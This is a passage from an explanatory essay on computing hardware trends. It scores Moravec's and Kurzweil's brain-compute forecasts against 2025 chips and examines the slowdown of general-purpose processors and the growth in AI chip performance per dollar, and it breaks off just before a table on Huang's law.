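In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to predict when a cheap computer would have as much processing power as a human brain. Such a forecast depends on both an estimate of the brain's power and a hardware trend, and either can be wrong. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec began with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec thought such machines would make economic sense once they cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

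*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the web page for Moravec's book, puts personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 20 doublings. These would have ended in 2017 at the annual doubling he reported for the late 1990s, or would end in 2027 at the 18-month doubling time he gave for the 1980s. His forecast gave a whole decade, which allowed for a considerable slowdown.

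Halfway through the forecast period, hardware was somewhat behind Moravec's curve. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) read his graph as predicting 2.3 million MIPS for $1,000 in 2015. She converted this to about $1 per billion FLOP/s and estimated the actual price at $3. A threefold error after 18 years is about what the simple formula predicts. The conversion is rough because MIPS and FLOP/s measure different kinds of work, and the ratio between them varies by machine.

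By 2025, a graphics card could roughly match Moravec's figure. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 went on sale that January at a list price of $999, with a peak speed of about 56 trillion FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, a common standard. If one floating-point operation counts as one instruction, that is 56 percent of Moravec's 100 million MIPS. At the ratio Grace used for 2015, 100 million MIPS would correspond to only 43 trillion FLOP/s, which the card exceeds. The card also needs the rest of a computer, but American consumer prices had roughly doubled since Moravec wrote, so his $1,000 was equivalent to about $2,000, enough to buy both.

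Moravec's forecast was less accurate for general-purpose processors, the kind in his data. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each running at five billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle, would reach 320,000 MIPS, about one three-hundredth of what he required. Graphics cards are much faster because they perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Most neural network computation has this form, but many ordinary programs do not.

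Moravec's forecast for memory failed badly. He assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which comes to 100 million megabytes. This matched a ratio he had observed since the earliest electronic computers, about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. The 2025 card has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of the requirement. The ratio no longer held, and extrapolating speed alone would not have revealed this.

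### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the processing power of a human brain around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he expected personal computers to reach that level around 2020. He put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he lowered the requirement to 10^16 calculations a second and kept the date.

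His hardware curve was a double exponential, fitted to twentieth-century machines. It gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys as:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000 and 5 × 10^16 for 2025. Its doubling time shrinks from 1.2 to 0.9 years over that period.

Kurzweil also assumed that from 2000 onwards computers would mostly run neural networks, and that each calculation would cost at most a hundredth as much as an ordinary one. Chipmakers did make these calculations cheaper, mainly by using less precise numbers. Nvidia advertises about 1.8 × 10^15 operations a second for the same $999 card, but this counts operations on 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. The saving over 32-bit arithmetic is at most a factor of 32, so Kurzweil was right that the calculations would get cheaper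 but overestimated by how much.

The table compares the forecasts with what each sum would buy at the card's list price. A multiple of 1 means the hardware exactly met the requirement. The first row is an older forecast, from the mid-1980s, that Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Forecast | Operations per second required | Price | Date | Multiple reached in 2025, 32-bit | Multiple reached in 2025, 4-bit peak |
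|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | 56 | 1,800 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 0.56 | 18 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2023 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2023 | 0.006 | 0.18 |

Adjusting for inflation would raise these multiples at most about threefold. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast therefore missed by a factor of about 11 to 360, depending on how much precision a simulated brain would need. At the 1.74-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for AI chips, closing the gap would take 6 to 15 years from 2025.

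Much of this error came from assuming that growth would keep accelerating. If Kurzweil had started from his value for 2000 and held the doubling time at 1.2 years, he would have predicted 4.4 × 10^15 for 2025, less than a tenth of what his formula gives. The card's 4-bit speed is within a factor of 2.5 of this constant-doubling prediction. Its 32-bit speed is nearly 80 times lower than the prediction, which implies a doubling time of 1.7 years from Kurzweil's value for 2000.

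The book also contains a slower forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil predicts in the main text that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s. The formula in the appendix reaches that level in about 2026. Anyone scoring his hardware forecast would first have to choose between the two.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed much more about the brain than about computers. With Moravec's requirement of 10^14 instructions per second, Kurzweil's formula gives 2017, the same year as Moravec's trend at annual doubling. Both used a figure of about 100 trillion connections between neurons, but Moravec's total works out to one instruction per connection per second and Kurzweil's to 200 calculations. The price history of computers can't show which of them was right about the brain.

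Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power rose 100-fold over about 25 years. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from a calculation for the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by the number of neurons would have brought the estimate back to 10^12, a hundredth of the figure he got from volume.

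Moravec supported the higher figure with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that share, and a brain estimate ten times higher would have fitted just as well if Kasparov had applied one three-hundredth.

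At the end of the 1970s, Moravec expected a supercomputer with the power of a brain in about 20 years, if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories did. He then estimated the brain's power at 10^12 instructions a second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, or a few times 10^12 instructions a second, so the hardware arrived about when he expected. By then, however, he had raised his estimate for the brain to 10^14, which left the same machines one or two orders of magnitude short.

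His later revision had less effect on the date. He changed the target from 10^13 operations for $10,000 to 10^14 for $1,000, which raised the required price-performance 100-fold, but in 2004 he still gave a date of about 2030. New data had persuaded him that computing costs were falling faster than he had thought in the 1980s, which offset his higher estimate for the brain.

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix gives an even wider range. He thought 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, but that simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19. The difference is about ten doublings, or 17 years at a doubling time of 1.74 years. Moravec's 10^14 is nearly 17 doublings, or 29 years, below the higher figure.

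In 2001 Kurzweil argued that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter, because changing the estimate by orders of magnitude moves the predicted date by relatively few years. Each order of magnitude adds 3.3 years if computing power doubles annually, but 5.8 years if doubling takes 1.74 years, so these errors matter more when hardware improves more slowly.

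## Has the improvement of general-purpose chips slowed?

General-purpose processors (CPUs), which fell about 300 times short of Moravec's forecast, now improve more slowly than in the 1990s by nearly every measure. But the date and size of the slowdown depend on the measure, and people who disagree about whether Moore's law is over are often talking about different measures.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Approximate break | Later pace |
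|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | doubled every 2.5 years | 2004 | about 1% a year |
| Speed on a single task | 50% a year | 2003 | 23%, then 12%, then about 3% a year |
| Total work done by all cores | about the same as for a single task | 2015 | slower |
| Transistors per chip | doubled every 2 years | 2000 or later | doubles every 3 to 3.5 years |
| Area of a memory cell | halved every 2 years | 2010 | almost no change in recent years |
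| Operations per joule | doubled every 1.6 years | 2000 | doubles every 2.5 years or more |
| Cost per transistor | fell with each generation | unclear | roughly flat |

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens to a chip's power consumption when its transistors shrink. A transistor that switches on and off uses power according to:

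P = C × V² × f

C is the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, so that twice as many transistors fit on the chip. Capacitance falls by the same factor. Signals travel a shorter distance, so the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Engineers also lower the voltage to 0.7 of its old value, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant and stops the thinner insulation from breaking down.

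The power per transistor is therefore 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses about the same power as before. Each generation gave manufacturers double the transistors and a 40 percent faster clock without making the chip hotter.

Manufacturers never followed this recipe exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until well into the 1990s, and they raised clock speeds much faster than better transistors alone would have allowed by splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps. Clock speeds rose about 200-fold between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and the last Pentium 4 chips around 2004. Over roughly the same period, power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold. Part of the growth in clock speed came from letting chips run hotter, which could not go on for long.

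The voltage could not keep falling either, because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but a little current flows even below that. To keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too, which increases leakage exponentially. In a good transistor, lowering the threshold by 70 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold. Cutting a 0.35-volt threshold by 30%, or 105 millivolts, therefore increases leakage about 30-fold in a single generation. This hardly mattered when transistors were large, because leakage started at a tiny level, but by the early 2000s it made up a substantial part of a processor's power consumption.

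If the voltage stays fixed, power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1.4 times its previous value, which is about the same, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. Five generations would multiply the chip's power by 32. Even if the clock speed stayed the same, each generation would raise the chip's power by 40 percent. Designers therefore have to slow or switch off part of the chip at any moment, a practice known as dark silicon.

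*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes Intel's 2004 cancellation of two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, to this power wall, and puts the practical limit on clock speed at around 4 billion cycles a second (4 GHz). The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also names power as the main reason clock speeds stalled. Sources date the end of Dennard scaling anywhere from 2004 to 2012 because voltages levelled off gradually. The stall in clock speeds can be dated more precisely. A fast desktop processor of 2025 runs at about 5 GHz, a quarter faster than one from two decades earlier.

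### Why cores multiplied

Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and using them for extra cores gave more computing for the same power. A slower core can run at a lower voltage, and its power use is roughly proportional to its speed times the square of its voltage. Two cores running at 80 percent of a single core's speed and voltage therefore use 2 × 0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 1.02 times as much power and do 1.6 times as much work, provided the work divides evenly between them.

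The case for multiple cores was strengthened by Pollack's rule, an empirical regularity that a single core's speed grows only as the square root of its number of transistors. Suppose a design has 150 million transistors for calculation and an existing core uses 25 million. One giant core would be √6, or 2.4, times as fast as the existing core, while six existing cores would do six times the work. Thirty small cores of 5 million transistors each would run at 45 percent of the existing core's speed but together do 13 times the work.

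Microprocessors have gone from one core to 32 over their history, according to Hennessy (2019), a computer scientist at Stanford. Amdahl's formula implies that programs with many steps that must run in sequence gain little from the extra cores.

### The speed of a single task

Hennessy and his co-author David Patterson have tracked single-processor speed through successive editions of their textbook. Its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, puts growth at about 25 percent a year for the first 25 years of electronic computers, and at roughly 35 percent after the microprocessor arrived in the late 1970s. From 1986 to about 2002, growth averaged 50 percent a year, doubling speed every 1.7 years. In their later figures, growth then fell to 23 percent a year until 2011 (doubling every 3.3 years), 12 percent until 2015 (every 6 years) and about 3 percent by 2018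 (every 23 years).

Pollack's rule explains much of the difference. Doubling the number of transistors in a core allows a better design that is 1.4 times as fast. While Dennard scaling worked, faster switching added another factor of 1.4, so a core's speed nearly doubled in each two-year generation. Without faster switching, a core becomes only 1.4 times as fast each generation, or 19 percent faster each year.

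Even that factor became hard to obtain. A fast core works on many instructions at once, so it has to predict which way the program will go at each branch. A modern core may have 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches. To predict all 15 correctly 90 percent of the time, it has to get each one right 99.3 percent of the time, since 0.993^15 is 0.90. Few ordinary programs are that predictable. When a prediction is wrong, the core discards the work that followed from it, which wastes energy. In one set of tests, an Intel Core i7 wasted 19 percent of its instructions this way.

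Estimates of how fast single-task speed grew after 2004 differ widely. Results on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs, give 23 percent a year, which amounts to a fivefold gain over the eight years from 2003 to 2011. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) quotes Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had predicted 19 percent a year but thought the outcome was closer to 5 percent, a gain of about half over the same eight years. It also reproduces a graph from AMD on which single-task speed had recently started to fall. Dally's figure should be treated with caution because Nvidia sells a rival kind of processor. But the SPEC figure probably overstates the hardware's improvement, because compilers (the software that translates programs into machine instructions) have been tuned to do well on the tests. On one SPEC test, scores rose 18-fold through compiler improvements alone.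 Some "single-core" results also came from compilers that spread the work over several cores.

Coyle and Hampton used the same benchmarks to compare how quickly chips finish one task with how many tasks they finish in a given time (throughput). Growth in single-task speed slowed around 2005, but throughput kept growing at roughly its earlier pace until around 2015. Since 2000, performance has risen about 100-fold, or a doubling every three and a half years. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the break years before fitting their lines, and chose 2015 partly to space the breaks evenly, so the data do not show that throughput growth slowed in exactly that year. Most of the machines tested are high-end servers, whose owners have enough separate tasks to keep all the cores busy.

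### Transistors per chip

Moore's law in the strict sense outlasted Dennard scaling, but it has slowed too. By 2018, Intel's processors had about one-fifteenth of the transistors that doubling every two years would have given them. If the whole gap opened after 2000, when the slowdown is usually thought to have begun, the number of transistors doubled about five times in 18 years, or once every 3.5 years, instead of nine times.

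More complete data should soon be available. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, has spent two years building a database of processors with colleagues at MIT and showed its first results in a talk on 16 October 2026. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) writes that Moore's law "is definitely slowing" and that data through 2025 prove it. His graph shows the average number of transistors on CPUs in each period since 1975, a straight line fitted to all fifty years, and a line that doubles every two years, but he gives no fitted rates.

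The single fitted line gives one rate for the whole period, so it cannot show when growth slowed. Averaging over all CPUs also measures something different from Moore's graph, which plotted only the most advanced chips. If manufacturers sell more small, cheap processors, the average can lag while the best chips keep up. The team plans to release the database at a supercomputing conference in November 2026. In late August, the MIT Processor DB website still listed the launch as "Late 2024 to Early 2025".

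### Memory cells

Processors keep the data they need most often in on-chip memory called SRAM, which normally stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Because these cells are so regular, chipmakers often use their size to judge a new generation of chips. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reports a history of cell sizes compiled by imec, a Belgian chip research centre. The cells shrank quickly from 1998 to 2010 and much more slowly after that, with no significant progress in the past few years.

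Mujtaba writes that the area of a cell halved every year until 2010, but halving every two years, the usual interval between generations, is far more plausible. Over twelve years, a cell would become 64 times smaller at the two-year pace and 4,096 times smaller at the one-year pace. By 2018 a cell took up about 0.025 square micrometres. At the two-year pace, it would have shrunk to about 0.0016 by 2026, but the 3-nanometre generation of 2023 left the size nearly unchanged.

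When logic shrinks but memory does not, a chip's overall density rises less than its logic density. In one Intel core design, caches made of this kind of memory take up about a third of the area. If logic density doubles and the caches stay the same size, the core shrinks to 1/3 + 1/3, or two-thirds, of its former area, so only 1.5 times as many cores fit on a chip. With the caches unchanged, no reduction in logic size could fit more than three times as many.

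### Cost per transistor

The evidence on cost is thinner because chipmakers keep their costs secret. Hennessy's 2019 slides describe a new era in which transistors "cost (even unused)", meaning that designers can no longer treat extra ones as nearly free. Bajarin estimates that cost has barely fallen for several generations and is now rising. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026), a review of a 2025 chip conference, says that improvements in density, power and chip cost "have slowed to a crawl". These are all analysts' judgements, and none comes with published accounts that an outsider could check.

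A rough calculation shows why a plateau is plausible. The consultancy IBS predicted that a factory for 2-nanometre chips would cost about $28 billion, 50 percent more than one for 3-nanometre chips. If both factories process the same number of wafers, the newer one has to put 50 percent more transistors on each wafer just to keep the factory cost per transistor the same. For a core like Intel's, with caches that no longer shrink, logic density would have to double to achieve this.

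### Operations per joule

Koomey and his colleagues found that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in computations per unit of electricity, doubled every 1.57 years from the 1940s to 2009, a regularity now called Koomey's law. Koomey writes in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that efficiency grew faster than average in the age of vacuum tubes and during the change to transistors, and more slowly while computers used individually wired transistors.

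*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that one operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes on the order of a trillionth of a joule in chips such as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. Energy per operation therefore fell by a factor of about 10^14, or 46 halvings in 70 years, one every year and a half. But the definition of an operation has changed, and the P100 is a graphics processor, so the series switches from general-purpose machines to specialised ones near its end.

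Later work on the series found that, for chips running at full load, the doubling time after 2000 was a little over two and a half years, which cuts the improvement per decade from about 80-fold to about 14-fold. The timing fits the end of Dennard scaling, when voltage stopped falling much from one generation to the next. Falling voltage had supplied most of the energy savings. In the formula above, lower capacitance alone saves 30 percent of the energy per switch in each generation, while lower capacitance and lower voltage together save 66 percent. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* describes the trend as flattening further as chips approach the minimum energy that current transistor technology allows.

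### What happened to prices?

Economists have disagreed about whether chips also stopped getting cheaper. The US producer price index showed processor prices barely falling from the late 2000s onwards, after steep declines in the 1990s. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that this slowdown came from how statisticians built the index.

The official price index tracks the price of each chip model from month to month. If a $300 chip falls to $150 when one twice as fast replaces it at $300, the index correctly records a halving. From the mid-2000s, however, Intel tended to leave the list prices of older chips unchanged. If the old chip stays at $300 until Intel stops listing it, the index records no change, although buyers now get twice the performance for their money.

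Byrne, Oliner and Sichel instead used a hedonic index. They estimated statistically how a chip's price depends on its performance, then tracked what a fixed level of performance would have cost each year. Their index fell by around 40 percent a year between 2009 and 2013, compared with less than 10 percent for the official index. The economist Kenneth Flamm also adjusted for quality but found that the decline in prices had slowed substantially.

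Hedonic results depend on what the researcher counts as quality. Extra cores count fully in an index based on throughput but hardly at all in one based on clock speed. Nordhaus rejected the method for computers because the features that matter keep changing, and he divided price by measured performance instead. Coyle and Hampton extended his approach and found a slowdown only from the mid-2010s, which supports Byrne, Oliner and Sichel for the years they studied. Coyle and Hampton also describe a later study by Byrne and others that measured chip output by counting transistors. It found a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s than official figures show. Forecasters should therefore not treat official price indexes as a record of technical progress.

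The best-known statements from chip company executives also use different measures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called Moore's law dead several times since 2017. Sims, in *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*, notes that in 2022 Huang was answering complaints about the higher prices of new graphics cards. His claim was therefore about the cost of a given amount of computing, and he had an obvious interest in making it. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, told an audience at MIT that the law still held but that doubling now took closer to three years than two. He was talking about the number of transistors, and Intel was trying to sell its manufacturing to customers who needed to believe in further progress.

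Both can be right, because transistor counts can double every three years while the cost of each transistor stays flat. Gelsinger also said that Intel hoped to go from 100 billion transistors in a package to a trillion by 2030. From 2023, that would mean doubling about every two years. But a package can hold several chips, so a manufacturer can meet the target by joining more silicon together, at a corresponding cost, without making transistors smaller.

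### Gains left in software and architecture

Programs can keep getting faster even if chips improve more slowly. In a 2020 article in *Science*, *There's plenty of room at the top*, Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that software, algorithms and processor design could still be greatly improved. During the decades when chips improved quickly, programmers had little reason to write efficient code, since the next year's processor would speed up whatever they wrote.

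Their main example is multiplying two square grids of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. Tao Schardl, a co-author, uses the same problem in an MIT course. The table gives the times from his *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023).

| Version of the program | Running time | Speed-up over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 seconds (5.8 hours) | |
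| Java | 2,387 seconds | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 seconds | 2.1 |
| C, with the loops in a better order | 178 seconds | 6.5 |
| The same, with compiler optimisation | 55 seconds | 3.3 |

Python is slow here because it interprets each step as the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops makes the program read numbers in the order they are stored in memory, so the processor waits less often for data, while the arithmetic stays the same.

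These changes make the program 385 times as fast, but it still reaches only 0.3 percent of the machine's peak speed. Leiserson and his co-authors also made it use every core, work on blocks small enough to fit in the caches, and use instructions that handle several numbers at once. Their final version was more than 60,000 times as fast as the Python original. If hardware speed doubled every two years, the same gain would take about 32 years.

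However, this example is unusually favourable. Matrix multiplication is simple, regular and easy to divide among cores, and specialists have already built fast versions into standard libraries, so most people who multiply large matrices already have most of this gain. Rewriting a program also speeds it up only once. Leiserson and his co-authors expected such improvements to arrive unevenly, one application at a time, whereas a better transistor had sped up nearly everything at once.

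Processor design offers gains of a similar kind. By one set of estimates, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but a general-purpose core uses another 20 to 40 to fetch and manage the instruction. Getting a number from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, as much energy as several hundred multiplications. A circuit built for one task avoids most of this overhead and can be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient. But it is useless for other tasks, and while CPUs were doubling in speed every 20 months, they could overtake a specialised chip before its sales had covered the cost of designing it. The slowdown of CPUs removed much of that risk, which helped make chips designed for AI worth building.

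## Are AI chips still improving exponentially?

AI chips have improved much faster than general-purpose processors, and their peak speed per dollar has grown by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year over the long run. But the growth has come in bursts, and much of it came from design changes that manufacturers cannot repeat.

### What a dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

The 49 percent annual rate quoted earlier comes from Epoch AI's estimates of the sales and prices of 24 AI chips. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so an excellent chip that few people buy has little effect.

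AI chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, such as 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. A chip usually runs twice as fast each time the length halves. To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations, so a switch to shorter numbers does not normally count as progress.

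By this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025. Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, and fitting an exponential to different periods gives very different growth rates.

| Quarters included in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 only | −3% | none |
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 7% | 10 years |
| Early 2023 to late 2024 | 19% | 4 years |
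| Early 2023 to late 2025 (Epoch AI's fit) | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | 83% | 1.1 years |
| Third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2025 | 136% | 0.8 years |

Epoch AI calculates that speed per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and that most of the later growth came from a single new generation of chips. Until late 2024, most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, offer about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. They accounted for 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79 percent a year later. By then most buyers had switched, and speed per dollar rose only 2.5 percent between the last two quarters of 2025.

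This is the staircase described earlier, with the step spread over about a year. The 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent reflects the uncertainty in fitting a straight line to twelve quarters, but not the chance that a three-year record contains one step instead of two. A longer comparison gives more reason to trust the estimate. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Over nine years, that gain in performance per dollar is also 49 percent a year.

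Changes in what people buy can move average speed per dollar even if no chip improves. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, and it offers a third as much speed per dollar as an H100. Its share of spending fell from a tenth in late 2024 to almost nothing a year later. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much speed per dollar as an H100, but Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

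### Nvidia's chips since 2007

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied the chips Nvidia offered rather than the ones people bought. They fitted exponential curves to data on 102 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2007 and 2025, and then to data on only the fastest one from each year. The table shows compound annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

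| Measure | All 102 GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% (1.4 years) | 69% (1.3 years) |
| 32-bit speed | 51% (1.7 years) | 58% (1.5 years) |
| Memory capacity | 23% (3.3 years) | 30% (2.7 years) |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% (3.4 years) | 30% (2.7 years) |
| Launch price | 15% (5.0 years) | 23% (3.4 years) |
| Power consumption | 5% (15 years) | 9% (8.5 years) |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% (2.0 years) | 38% (2.2 years) |
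| 16-bit speed per watt | 55% (1.6 years) | 55% (1.6 years) |

The best chips got faster partly because buyers paid more for them and supplied them with more electricity. The fastest GPU used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. 16-bit speed doubles every 1.4 years, or every 2 years after adjusting for price.

The rate of 41 percent per dollar is not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting it would add two or three percentage points, which would put it well inside Epoch AI's interval, but the two studies count different things. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speed for the older chips. Their 16-bit trend therefore includes a one-time gain from the switch to shorter numbers. They also found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, because Nvidia's large customers negotiate prices privately.

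Two earlier Epoch AI studies, from 2023 and 2024, gave lower estimates of growth in 16-bit speed, at 36 percent a year, and in speed per dollar, at 30 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI included about 170 devices of many kinds, some of them rarely used, and it measured ordinary circuits separately from the specialised matrix circuits that Nvidia added in 2017. Separate trends leave out the jump from one kind of circuit to the other. That jump is part of how much faster AI chips have become, but there is a good case for leaving it out of a forecast, because chipmakers have already made the switch.

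Del Sozzo and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate and did not test whether the rate had changed. They doubt these trends will continue, because many of the gains came from what they call short-term solutions.

### Where the speed came from

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in a talk that the peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU had increased 5,000-fold over twelve years, or about a doubling every year (Dally 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

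| Source of the gain | Factor over twelve years | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | Only a few bits are left |
| Instructions that do more work | about 13 | Almost used up |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 | Yes, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Only if models contain more zeros |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 | Yes, at extra cost |

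The factor of 13 is the part of the gain that the other four factors don't account for. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), an earlier talk, gives it as 12.5 in its slides for the decade to 2023. Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3, or about 10 percent a year. Dally measured the manufacturing factor by performance per watt, so it excludes the extra speed a chip gains by using more power.

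The gain from instructions came from reducing the overhead per operation. By Dally's estimates, fetching one instruction and its data took about 30 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition it specified took 1.5, so overhead consumed 95 percent of the energy. In 2017 Nvidia introduced matrix units called tensor cores. With a single instruction, a tensor core multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers and adds the result to a third. This takes 128 operations, which use 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead. The energy per operation falls from 15.8 to 1.1 picojoules, a 14-fold saving. In the latest chips, overhead takes about 11 percent of the energy, so removing all of it would make them only about 12 percent more efficient.

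Shorter numbers save energy because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the length cuts the work to about a quarter, so designers can fit more multipliers for the same power. Dally gets his factor of 32 this way, although a given chip usually only doubles its speed with each halving. At that rate, going from 16 bits to 4 makes a chip four times as fast. Going from 4 bits to 1 would quadruple its speed again, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 1-bit number only two.

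So far, language models have worked well at 4 bits. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4 lowered its scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning from 85 to 84 and from 81 to 80, and raised its mathematics test score from 89 to 91. Nvidia produced these figures for its own format. In a training comparison the paper cites, a rival 4-bit format needed 36 percent more text to reach the same quality, which would cancel much of the gain in speed.

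Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, which includes the GB300, is an exception to the doubling rule. Nvidia gives its peak 4-bit speed as 15,000 trillion operations a second, which is three times its 8-bit speed rather than twice. The extra speedup is a one-time gain. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that Nvidia made room for the extra 4-bit circuits by removing many of the 64-bit ones, which scientists use for simulations.

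This exception also affects Epoch AI's series, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. That cancels the gain from shorter numbers only if speed exactly doubles each time the length is halved. For the GB300, the product is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 8. Judging by its figures, Epoch AI seems to have used the 4-bit speed. Using the 8-bit speed instead would lower the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 from 49 to about 40 percent a year.

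Skipping zeros doubles the peak speed only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Some models can be adapted to this pattern with little loss of accuracy, but many users leave the feature off. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore report trends both with and without it.

The last factor in Dally's list comes from using more silicon. Each Blackwell GPU is two chips, or dies, joined to work as one. Both are close to the largest size a printing machine can expose at once. Dally conceded that "we kind of cheated a little bit" in counting them as one GPU. Nvidia can join more dies in later products, so this kind of growth can continue. But each extra die costs money and uses power, so adding dies increases speed per GPU, not speed per dollar or per watt.

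### Huang's law

The rapid improvement of these chips is popularly called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* coined the term and a *Wall Street Journal* column popularized it. The law has no fixed definition. Nvidia has used it for a thousandfold gain in ten years, and in 2024 Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight.

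Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the 2024 version for mixing different kinds of operation. That version compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2016 with a Blackwell GPU's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in 2024, a figure calculated on the assumption that half the numbers are zero. The table removes these differences one at a time to show how much each contributes. Each row keeps the corrections above it.

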